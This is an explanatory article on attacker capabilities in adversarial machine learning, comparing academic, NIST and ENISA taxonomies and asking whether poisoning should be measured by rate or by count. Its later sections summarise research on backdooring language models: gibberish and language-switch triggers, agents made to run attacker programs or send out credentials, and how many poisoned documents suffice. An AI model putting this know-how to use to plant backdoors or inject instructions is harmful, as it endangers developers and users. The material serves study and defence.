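# What Attackers Are Assumed to Control in Adversarial Machine Learning: Training Data, Queries and Inputs

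## What does it mean to describe an attacker by what they can control?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that a programmer wrote, so a person who supplies some of the examples, or who chooses what the finished model reads, can change what it does without breaking into a computer. Researchers usually start by specifying how much of the training data the imagined attacker can control, how many requests the attacker can send, and which changes the attacker can make to an input. Most results in the field hold only under those assumptions.

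### Training, deployment and who has access

A model is first trained and then deployed. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs fit a set of examples. During deployment, the weights usually stay fixed while the model handles new inputs. Some systems, including many spam filters, keep learning from the inputs they receive in use.

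In supervised learning, every training example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of security in machine learning, gives the example of program files labeled malicious or benign. The model learns to label new files the same way.

Self-supervised learning does not need people to label the data, because the algorithm takes the answers from the data itself. For example, it hides the next word of a text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that word better. Any text can therefore serve as training material, which is why developers of large language models can use so much of it. The first training stage, pretraining, uses examples from across the internet and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised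 chips. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the developer or somebody else trains the model further on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as a collection of radiological images.

Most people use models without having a copy of them, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to a model on the developer's machines and receive outputs. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on data they upload. So different outsiders control different things. People who write web pages may have their text included in the pretraining data, fine-tuning customers supply a small dataset directly, and ordinary API customers choose only their own inputs.

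### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to ruin a system for everyone, to get one particular wrong answer, or to extract something secret. Knowledge ranges from almost nothing (a black-box attack) to the full design and weights (a white-box attack). Capabilities are what the attacker can change or submit. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes having access to something from being able to alter it.

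An attacker can know everything about a model and still control only its input, as a test of Gmail's malware scanning shows. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to guess the type of an attached file so that the right scanner can examine it. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was running the same ones. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested the system with Gmail's permission in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They could therefore know everything about the network, but they could change only the file they were sending. Altering 13 bytes made Magika misjudge the file type in 90% of cases.

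Query access is hard to classify as either knowledge or capability. Carlini and colleagues treat a limited number of queries as a degree of knowledge, while Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list query access as a capability in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's choice is clearer because it separates the power to query, which an operator grants and can withdraw, from the knowledge an attacker gains from the answers.

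An attacker's capability needs its own numerical limits, because without them there is nothing to analyse. An attacker who can rewrite the whole training set can teach the model anything, as Papernot and colleagues point out, and one who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog has not fooled an image classifier. Capability is also the part of the threat that an operator can most easily limit, by capping contributions, restricting requests or checking inputs. The attacker chooses the goal, and defenders should not rely on the attacker's lack of knowledge. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows its design, so Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume the attacker knows everything except small, replaceable secrets such as cryptographic keys.

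### Training data, queries and inputs

Attackers exercise control in three main places, though published taxonomies list further powers, such as altering the source code of the learning algorithm.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers measure it either as a poison rate, the poisoned share of all training data, or as a poison count, the number of poisoned examples. An early theorem by Kearns and Li, which Papernot and colleagues summarise, is stated in terms of the poison rate. It shows that a learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε only if the attacker can tamper with at most a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the examples. For an error rate of 10%, that limit is about 9%.

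The usual measure of control over queries is the query budget, the number of requests an attacker may send to the deployed model. Attackers use queries to find inputs that fool the model, or to collect enough of its answers to build a copy.

At deployment, the attacker may also control the input itself. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model gets it wrong. A perturbation budget ε usually limits the alteration, so the attacker may use any altered input x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input and D measures the distance between the two. With images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel, so ε caps how much each pixel can change. The small budget approximates a requirement that is hard to write as a formula, that the picture should still show what it showed before.

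That substitute works poorly for language models because attackers often add text, whereas an image attacker would make small changes to pixels. As Vassilev and colleagues note, a language model receives data and instructions through one channel, so a sentence planted in a web page or an email can steer a model that reads it on a user's behalf. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The corresponding quantity for language models is how much of the context window (all the material the model reads when it produces a response) the attacker wrote, as a share of the whole.

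A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase or a small patch in the corner of a picture. Somebody has to get the trigger into the training examples, and later somebody has to get it into an input. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and testing data, their term for inputs at deployment. The attack fails if the trigger never appears in an input, or if the model was not trained on the poisoned examples. The second step may take the attacker little effort, though, if the trigger is something that ordinary users type anyway.

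### One spam filter, three attackers

Suppose three people want to interfere with a spam filter that scores each incoming email by its words. A sender can only write emails and never learns how the filter classified them. A user of the mail service can mark emails as spam or not spam. A customer can submit test messages and see the verdicts.

| Attacker | Training data | Queries | Inputs at deployment |
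|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Writes message bodies, but the filter trains on them as spam. Poison rate: the sender's share of the mail used for training | 0 | Full text of their own messages |
| Marking user | Sets labels, writes no text. Poison count: marks allowed per account, times accounts held | 0 beyond their own mail | None |
| Querying customer | None, if the service keeps test messages out of training | Whatever the service allows | Full text of test messages, and of real ones if they also send mail |

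The sender's case goes back to 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could write the bodies of emails but not the headers, and that the filter would always train on those emails as spam. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of p / (p + q), where p is the fraction of spam that contains the word and q is the fraction of legitimate mail that does. If a training set has 10,000 emails, half of them spam, a word that occurs in 20 legitimate emails and one spam email scores about 0.05, which is strongly legitimate. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises its score to about 0.83, and legitimate mail that uses the word starts to look like spam.

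An attack email that contains a whole dictionary does this to thousands of words at once. With attack emails making up 1% of the training messages, Nelson and colleagues got the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough to make most people switch it off. The 1% is a share of messages, and a poison rate is hard to interpret without knowing the unit. At 2% of messages, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset.

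A user who marks messages, by contrast, controls the labels but not the text. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on Google's anti-abuse work, describes spammer groups that reported masses of spam as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. One of Bursztein's remedies is to limit how many training examples each user can contribute. Under such a limit, one user can do almost nothing, so the attack depends on how many accounts the attacker holds. Bursztein also notes that black markets sell accounts, so the limit mainly makes the attack more expensive rather than preventing it.

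*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how much queries help an attacker who pads spam with words typical of legitimate mail. It counted how many words the attacker needed to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Against a simple naive Bayes filter, an attacker without queries needed about 112 words, chosen by comparing public collections of text. About 3,000 queries reduced that to 59 words, and about 62,000 queries to 29. A more accurate maximum-entropy filter was harder to beat without queries but easier to beat with them. The attacker needed 149 words without queries, 20 after about 4,300 queries, and 9 after about 69,000.

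Now suppose the service blocks padding beyond 50 words. Most of the spam that the naive Bayes filter blocks then stays blocked when the sender pads it, but the same filter fails against a customer who can make 62,000 queries.

Retraining also changes what an attacker can control. It was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. After they retrained both filters on the padded messages, the filters caught roughly as much spam as before the attack. But the sender of dictionary emails can poison a filter only if it retrains on incoming mail. Freezing the filter prevents the sender and the marking user from adding any poisoned training data, while giving the customer plenty of time to look for good words.

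One person may also hold several of these powers. A sender who controls mailboxes on the service can both write the text and set the label. Nelson and colleagues expected this to be the stronger position, since it could put spam into inboxes as well as push legitimate mail out. A backdoor requires the same control, because the attacker plants a phrase in mail marked as legitimate and then uses it in a later campaign. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) found that newer filters, which they built from the language models BERT and GPT-2, were susceptible to both modified emails and poisoned training data.

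### What the numbers are for

Stating what an attacker can do makes attacks easier to compare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines that act in the world, notes that success rates cannot be compared directly across threat models, because two attacks with the same 90% rate may assume quite different powers. Nasr and colleagues measure an attacker's power by the number of bytes changed. They concede that this is not an ideal measure, since an attacker can change a thousand bytes of malware as easily as ten and it will still run, but they keep it because it ranks defences. After they hardened Magika, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a position paper on language models, adds that the attacker's computing effort should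 also be stated.

Numerical limits also define what a defence is claimed to withstand. If its designers claim robustness to changes of size 1.5 under one distance measure, Carlini and colleagues argue, an attack that uses a different measure may be informative but does not break the defence. Without any such limit, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Attackers within the same limit can still differ in their goals and knowledge. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that tests how each incoming email would affect the filter and discards the harmful ones. In a small trial it caught every dictionary email and no innocent ones. It could not identify emails aimed at blocking one future message, such as a competitor's bid, because their damage does not show up on the mail already received. An attacker who sends these emails has the same kind of control over training data,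 but also knows something about the target. In one experiment, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the verdict on 60% of the targeted emails.

Describing an attacker's capabilities helps an operator decide which attacks to worry about, provided the assumed capabilities resemble the real ones. Grosse and colleagues found in a survey of 271 practitioners that the two often differ. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, gives an example from the company's anti-spam system. One of the system's models is a component deep inside the product that outsiders cannot interact with directly, so Kaspersky ranks poisoning as far more dangerous to it than crafted inputs. The ranking could easily be reversed for a filter that any customer can query.

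## Which capabilities do NIST, ENISA and academic taxonomies list, and where do they differ?

Lists of attacker capabilities have been published since at least 2006, for different purposes. Academic researchers wanted to compare attacks. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, wanted to standardize terms. ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, wanted to catalogue what can go wrong with an AI system. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, in which a sender fills emails with ordinary words and the filter trains on them as spam, fits somewhere in every scheme, but each scheme records different facts about it.

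### The academic line

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks along three axes, of which only influence concerns the attacker's capability. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack targets the trained model without interfering in training, for example by probing it for mistakes. The other two axes describe the attacker's goal, namely whether the attack targets particular inputs or any input, and whether it is meant to get something past the system or to make the system unusable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) keeps this scheme and adds loss of privacy to the possible harms.

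Under this scheme the dictionary attack is causative, indiscriminate and directed at availability, because it makes people stop using the filter. This classification is correct, but it leaves out nearly everything about how strong the sender is. Someone who contributes one email and someone who contributes half the training set are both causative attackers. The exploratory category is just as broad, since it includes both a spammer who never queries the filter and a customer who sends it tens of thousands of test messages.

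*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) keeps the causative/exploratory distinction but replaces the other categories with limits on the attacker. The limits specify how far the attacker can change the proportions of the classes, how many examples of each class the attacker controls in training and at deployment, and which features the attacker can change and by how much. A feature is a measurable property of the input, such as whether an email contains a given word. The limits must fit the application. For example, malware must still run after the attacker has altered it, and some features cannot change independently of others. An evaluator raises the limits step by step and records how the classifier's performance falls. These limits can express nearly everything Nelson and colleagues assumed about the SpamBayes attacker, who adds emails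 only to the spam class, up to 1% of all training messages, writes any words in the body but none in the headers, and changes nothing at deployment.

The 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues goes back to categories but divides training-time power more finely. From weakest to strongest, the attacker can read some of the training data, inject new examples, modify existing ones, or corrupt the learning algorithm. The dictionary attack counts as injection because the sender can add mail but cannot edit other people's. For the deployed model, the survey separates attackers who know its internals from those who can only probe it, so its list mixes knowledge with capability.

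### FAIL and the idea of leverage

By 2018 the vocabulary had become a problem in its own right. One study's "black-box" attacker knew every feature that the target model used, while another's could see only raw data. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed describing attackers along four dimensions instead. Writing x_i for the i-th feature of an input x, these are:

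- **Features:** the set R = {x_i : x_i is readable}, the features the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithm:** A′, the learning algorithm with which the attacker prepares the attack, which may differ from the target's.
- **Instances:** S′, the labeled training examples available to the attacker.
- **Leverage:** W = {x_i : x_i is writable}, the features the attacker can modify.

The first three describe knowledge, so leverage is the only capability among the four. In a poisoning attack, leverage limits how far the crafted examples can move the model's decision boundary, the line between one class and another. Features the attacker cannot change may also cancel the effect of those they changed. An attacker with limited leverage can partly compensate by planting more examples or changing more of the features they can modify.

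Working out W for a real system takes care. Suciu and colleagues studied a program that uses Twitter posts and vulnerability databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. The attacker cannot add a training example, because each example is a real vulnerability, but can post tweets that change an existing example's features. The attacker can therefore modify training data but not inject it, the reverse of the email sender. Posting tweets to shift the word counts also raises the number of tweets, which is itself a feature.

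The four dimensions of the FAIL model don't include limits on the number of poisoned examples or queries. Suciu and colleagues treat these as "budget" constraints specific to each attack. The dimensions don't include control over labels either. StingRay, the poisoning attack they used to test the model, assumes that the attacker doesn't control the labels. In their example, the developer of a malicious Android app adds a few of its features to harmless apps, and whoever labels the training data still correctly marks those apps as harmless. A detector trained on enough of them lets the malicious app through.

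StingRay also relies on the attacker influencing which examples the model sees together during training, a capability that has no letter in FAIL. Suciu and colleagues attacked an image classifier that trained on 32 pictures at a time. They tried filling 4, 16 or all 32 places in a batch with poisoned pictures and kept whichever number worked best.

FAIL is most useful for finding unstated assumptions. For each published attack, Suciu and colleagues asked whether the threat model set a limit along each dimension and whether the experiments tested it. Carlini and Wagner's well-known evasion attack explicitly assumes that the attacker knows the model completely, and it does not need the training set, but its description does not discuss knowledge of the features. Suciu and colleagues asked similar questions about defences. The SpamBayes defence that discards emails harming the filter assumes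 that the attacker does not know the training set, but nobody had tested it against an attacker who knew enough about everything else. The StingRay attack got past it without knowing the training set.

In the dictionary attack, the attacker controls the words in an email's body but not its headers. The attacker needs to know that the filter scores words, but does not need to see its training mail. In the worked example, the attacker used 101 emails against a training set of 10,000.

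### The NIST lists

Vassilev and colleagues give one list for predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, and another for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The predictive list in the March 2025 edition has six capabilities:

- **Training data control:** inserting or modifying a subset of the training examples.
- **Model control:** changing the model's parameters, either by building in a hidden trigger or by sending malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants train one model jointly.
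- **Testing data control:** altering inputs at deployment.
- **Label limit:** a restriction on the attacker's control over training labels.
- **Source code control:** changing the code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator or the outside libraries it uses.
- **Query access:** submitting inputs and receiving labels or confidence scores.

A diagram in the taxonomy links each class of attack to the capabilities it needs, and some attacks can be carried out with more than one set of them. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor through the source code instead of the training data, particularly when the victim has outsourced training.

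Label limit is the only one of the six capabilities on NIST's list that restricts the attacker, so removing it from a threat model would give the attacker control of the labels. Under NIST's definitions, ordinary poisoning assumes that the attacker sets the labels, while clean-label poisoning assumes that the attacker does not. An entry called "label control" would record the same distinction as a power, like the other five. By these definitions, the dictionary attack combines training data control with label limit, so it counts as clean-label poisoning aimed at availability.

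NIST drops two distinctions from the academic work. It merges injecting examples with modifying them. It also describes FAIL as a framework for classifying gray-box attacks, in which the attacker knows part of the system, but leaves leverage out of its own capabilities. Its list for predictive AI therefore has no way to show that the SpamBayes attacker can write email bodies but not headers.

The generative list has four capabilities. Training data control is unchanged. Query access is described in more detail. It varies with how much the caller can steer generation, for example by changing the randomness of the output or making particular words more likely, and with how much the model returns, such as probabilities or several alternative answers. Model control now covers public fine-tuning services and openly available weights. Resource control, which is new, means changing documents, web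 pages or other material that the model will read while it runs, and it is the capability behind indirect prompt injection.

Testing data control, label limit and source code control have no entries here. Testing data control has in effect split into query access, which a person who types a prompt has, and resource control, which a person who plants text for a model to read on someone else's behalf has. These two attackers differ a great deal, since the one who plants text may never see an answer. Dropping label limit makes sense for pretraining on raw text, where whoever writes a page also writes the words the model learns to predict. It makes less sense for later training stages in which people rate a model's answers, and Vassilev and colleagues themselves mention poisoning there.

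NIST's classification of fine-tuning services is harder to defend. A customer of such a service uploads examples and the provider's software changes the weights, so the customer directly controls the data. By contrast, someone with a copy of the weights can set any parameter to any value. NIST lists both under model control, although the provider can inspect and reject the customer's upload but can do nothing about the copy.

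In the previous edition, NIST (2024), this list had source code control instead of model control, because an attacker on public repositories could wrap a harmless model in malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file. The 2025 edition leaves more such attacks to conventional cybersecurity and concentrates on those that exploit how models learn. The 2024 entry for query access did not mention differences in output detail. In the predictive list, the 2024 edition called the clean-label assumption "a realistic poisoning scenario", a remark that the 2025 edition omits.

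After publication, NIST corrected the author affiliations and found an error on the page that holds the index of attacks, according to Vassilev and colleagues' publication page. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a successor as an initial public draft, with comments open until 18 December. It keeps the arrangement by goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to the accompanying bulletin (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, which use tools to carry out tasks, and adds an index of attacks on them. That focus should give resource control more weight, because an agent reads web pages, files and the results of its own actions as it works. The March 2025 edition remains the latest finished version while the draft is out for comment.

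### ENISA's threats, assets and actors

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, from December 2020, follows five steps: decide which security properties the system should have, map the system, identify its assets, identify threats to them, and look for vulnerabilities. None of these steps involves specifying what an attacker can do. The result is a table of 74 threats, each with a description, the properties it may damage and the kinds of asset it affects. The threats range from deliberate abuse to outages, natural disasters and legal action, and some appear twice because they can be malicious or accidental. Some threats, such as floods, involve no attacker, which may be one reason the table isn't organised by attacker capabilities.

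ENISA describes attackers in a separate short section, mostly by motive or skill. Cybercriminals want money, competitors want market share, and "script kiddies" run other people's programs because they cannot write their own. But ENISA defines insiders by their access to an organisation's networks.

ENISA's descriptions of threats do include attacker capabilities. In its example of a backdoor, the attacker gets a picture with a certain pixel pattern into a surveillance camera's training data under the label "policeman", and later walks past the camera with a gun, wearing a T-shirt with that pattern, without setting off an alarm. The attacker needs to insert a picture, choose its label and appear in front of the camera wearing the pattern. The table lists only data as the affected asset and integrity as the damaged property. The dictionary attack fits more than one row. It is data poisoning,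 and it also comes close to "overloading" a labelled dataset, which means adding examples until any model trained on it is useless.

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (December 2021) has a shorter list of six threats and seven sub-threats. It marks the lifecycle stages at which each can occur, which roughly indicates the access involved. Poisoning is possible at eight of the ten stages and label modification at four. The dictionary attack is poisoning without label modification. A second table lists the vulnerabilities behind each threat. Several of these are attacker capabilities described from the operator's side, including "use of uncontrolled data", the use of unreliable sources for labels, outputs that reveal too much about the model, and inputs that the attacker fully controls.

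Treating these as flaws works when the operator can remove them, as when a company chooses a better source of labels. A public chatbot, however, exists so that strangers can type whatever they like into it, which makes full control over the input part of its design. Its operator needs to know how much strangers can do with that access, and a list of vulnerabilities is a poor source of that information.

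### How much, and of what

The table compares what each scheme lists. "No entry" means that the scheme's list of capabilities, or of threats in ENISA's case, has no item for that subject, even if the surrounding text mentions it.

| Scheme | Amount or category | Labels | Output detail | Physical access | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, Huang and colleagues: influence | Category | No entry | No entry | No entry | Predates it |
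| Biggio and colleagues | Amounts: examples per class, features and size of change | Counts examples by class | No entry | No entry | Predates it |
| Papernot and colleagues | Category | No entry | No entry | No entry | Predates it |
| Suciu and colleagues: FAIL | A set of writable features, with separate budgets for examples and queries | No entry | No entry | No entry | Predates it |
| Vassilev and colleagues: predictive AI | Category | Label limit | Labels or confidence scores, as examples | No entry | No entry |
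| Vassilev and colleagues: generative AI | Category, with degrees of query access | No entry | Probabilities, number of alternatives | No entry | Resource control, with no share |
| ENISA, 2020 | Category | Label manipulation, as a threat | Leaks through outputs, as a threat | Attacks on hardware | No entry |
| ENISA, 2021 | Category, by life-cycle stage | Label modification, as a sub-threat | Excessive detail, as a vulnerability | No entry | No entry |

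The physical column has one entry, ENISA's "physical attacks", which covers theft of equipment and damage to it, not physical access to a model's input. ENISA's most vivid examples of such access, the T-shirt and a picture projected onto a house to make a self-driving car brake, appear as illustrations under other headings. NIST's testing data control covers both an attacker who edits a file and one who must print a pattern and wear it, although the second has much less precise control.

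Some papers make finer distinctions to judge the risk to a particular installation. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes eleven levels of access, and *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) scores attacks partly by the target's deployment environment. More levels make it easier to describe an attacker's access, but the amount still has to be stated, because a person who can add one email to a filter's training set has the same level of access as a person who can add a thousand.

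A general taxonomy can require each paper to state how much data the attacker controls, without setting a figure itself. Biggio and colleagues do this, and so do the budgets that accompany FAIL. There is a case for leaving figures out of the taxonomy, because the amount of data an outsider can reach depends on the application, and any figure printed in a standard would soon be wrong for some applications. Vassilev and colleagues, who set out to establish a common language, decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk for the same reason. But NIST's definition of training data control specifies only "a subset", so two papers can both claim to assume it when one attacker wrote a single web page and the other wrote a tenth of the dataset.

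In discussing how generative models are trained, the 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy reported that researchers had caused targeted failures by poisoning only 0.001% of a web-scale dataset. The 2025 edition, describing poisoning of the same kind of model, refers instead to "a relatively small portion of the total dataset". Even the older figure doesn't determine how many examples an attacker must poison, since 0.001% is ten examples in a dataset of a million and 10,000 in a dataset of a billion.

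## Should control over training data be counted as a fraction or as a number of examples?

A poison rate and a poison count describe the same attack if the dataset's size is fixed, but not if the dataset grows. If success depends on the rate, the attacker must write ten times as many poisoned examples for a dataset ten times as large, so the larger size protects the developer. If success depends on the count, the attacker needs no more examples than before and has more places to put them.

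### Why researchers began with the rate

A rate suits theoretical work, which often treats each training example as poisoned with probability ε and clean with probability 1 − ε, then analyzes what happens as the number of examples grows. Such an analysis can't capture a fixed count of poisoned examples, because their share of the data shrinks to zero. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) still uses a rate. Its attacker alters a fixed fraction of the training set, always less than half, while the numbers of examples and features grow together without limit.

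According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work mostly kept poisoning rates at 5% or less because an outsider can influence only a small part of the data and must not alert the developer. A developer who plants the backdoor has neither constraint and can poison all of the data.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, also expressed the attacker's control over pretraining data as a fraction. They assumed an attacker who can insert documents amounting to 0.1% of all tokens (words or pieces of words), or a billion tokens in every trillion, and argued that edits to Wikipedia alone could reach that share. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They then turned each into a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on sample answers, followed by direct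 preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product, or one false fact, for every user. All but the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect after both steps. For the gibberish attack, they lowered the poisoning rate tenfold at a time, and it still worked at 0.001%.

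Every model in this experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the fraction and the number of examples the attacker controlled rose and fell together, and the results cannot show which of them mattered.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their fraction of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. To separate the amount of data from the size of the model, they also trained the two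 smaller models on half and double the usual amount. With three random seeds for each of the 24 combinations, they trained 72 models.

The attack was the gibberish backdoor again. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ), where pₜ is the probability that the model gives token t after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. They had the model continue each of 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, since the text is then noticeably degraded.

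With 250 documents, every size of model ended training with an increase above 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed everywhere. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which allows a comparison with the older assumption:

| Model | Training tokens | Documents that make up 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
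| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

An attacker budgeting by the 0.1% rule would write about 155,000 documents for the largest model, some 620 times as many as it took.

The point in training at which the backdoor appears also supports counting examples. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, all four models in the 500-document runs began to respond to the trigger after roughly a quarter of training, when they had seen about 125 poisoned documents. In the 250-document runs, the 7 and 13 billion parameter models began to respond a little past the halfway point, after about 140. A run with 100 poisoned documents ends before the model has seen that many. For the smaller models, halving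 or doubling the clean data hardly changed how many poisoned documents they saw before the backdoor appeared.

"Near-constant" describes the runs with 500 poisoned documents better than those with 250. With 250, the smallest model learned the backdoor later and less strongly than the larger models, ending at an increase of about 240 while the others reached 400 or more. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by extra clean data.

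Zhang and colleagues' results agree with this when their poisoning rates are converted to token counts. Their gibberish attack clearly worked at 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens, but not at 100,000. The threshold that Souly and colleagues found falls within that range, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents).

### What the constant depends on

Gibberish is easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Instead of pretraining from scratch, they resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, the attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants) was similar whenever the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The arrangement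 of the examples mattered somewhat. A model updates its weights after each batch of examples, and when poison filled more of a batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on the number of updates containing poison, which would make scattered poison more efficient than concentrated poison.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The German backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes. Fifty examples make up 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. A backdoor for harmful requests in Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

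Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to these results. For the German backdoor, the formula for the success rate is (2/n)^(0.9^β), where n is the dataset size and β is the number of poisoned examples. It predicts 80% success with about 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000. The actual runs needed 50 to 90, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula. Still, the formula's weak dependence on n matches what they observed.

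The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, changed the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the size of the dataset did. Lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A "constant" count is therefore constant only for a given training recipe. The number needed also depends on which examples the attacker picks. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the model, the clean data, the trigger and the count fixed, and different selections from one pool of poisoned examples still gave success rates from 3% to 80%.

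An attacker needs more poisoned examples when the backdoor's rule is harder to learn. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted backdoors that fire only when all of k chosen strings appear in the input, with k from 1 to 10, and the number of examples needed grew with k. In another test, the trigger was a sequence of 16 numbers with a large value at one secret position. One model distinguished triggers from other inputs with 58% accuracy after training on 100 poisoned triggers and 91% after 10,000, where guessing gives 50%. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, four models did no better than guessing with 10,000 triggers.

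Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested a more harmful backdoor in 161 fine-tuning runs. It makes an AI agent send out the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

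The share of poisoned examples in that experiment also affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When they did outnumber clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor therefore needs a minimum number of poisoned examples but must also keep their share below a maximum.

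### Whether the backdoor survives later training

A backdoor planted during pretraining is of little use to an attacker if later training removes it. Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data alone, and the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also simulated safety training by showing the model German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 cut it to almost zero in Pythia. But these examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor could not write them on purpose.

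The evidence from more ordinary later training is mixed. The harmful-request backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted did not survive SFT and DPO. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during SFT. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus so that an agent working in a command line would download and run an attacker's program when it met the trigger. At 4 billion parameters, with a kind of file path as the trigger, this backdoor survived clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with attack success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after each stage. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. This measure is generous, but an agent in wide use would meet the trigger many times.

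The trigger made a large difference. When a rare string of characters replaced the file path, the final figure was 10.5%. Model size also made a large difference. The file-path backdoor reached only 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. All three models had the same corpus and the same poison, so neither the rate nor the count can explain the difference between sizes. The largest model still showed some success at a rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that were enough to produce gibberish.

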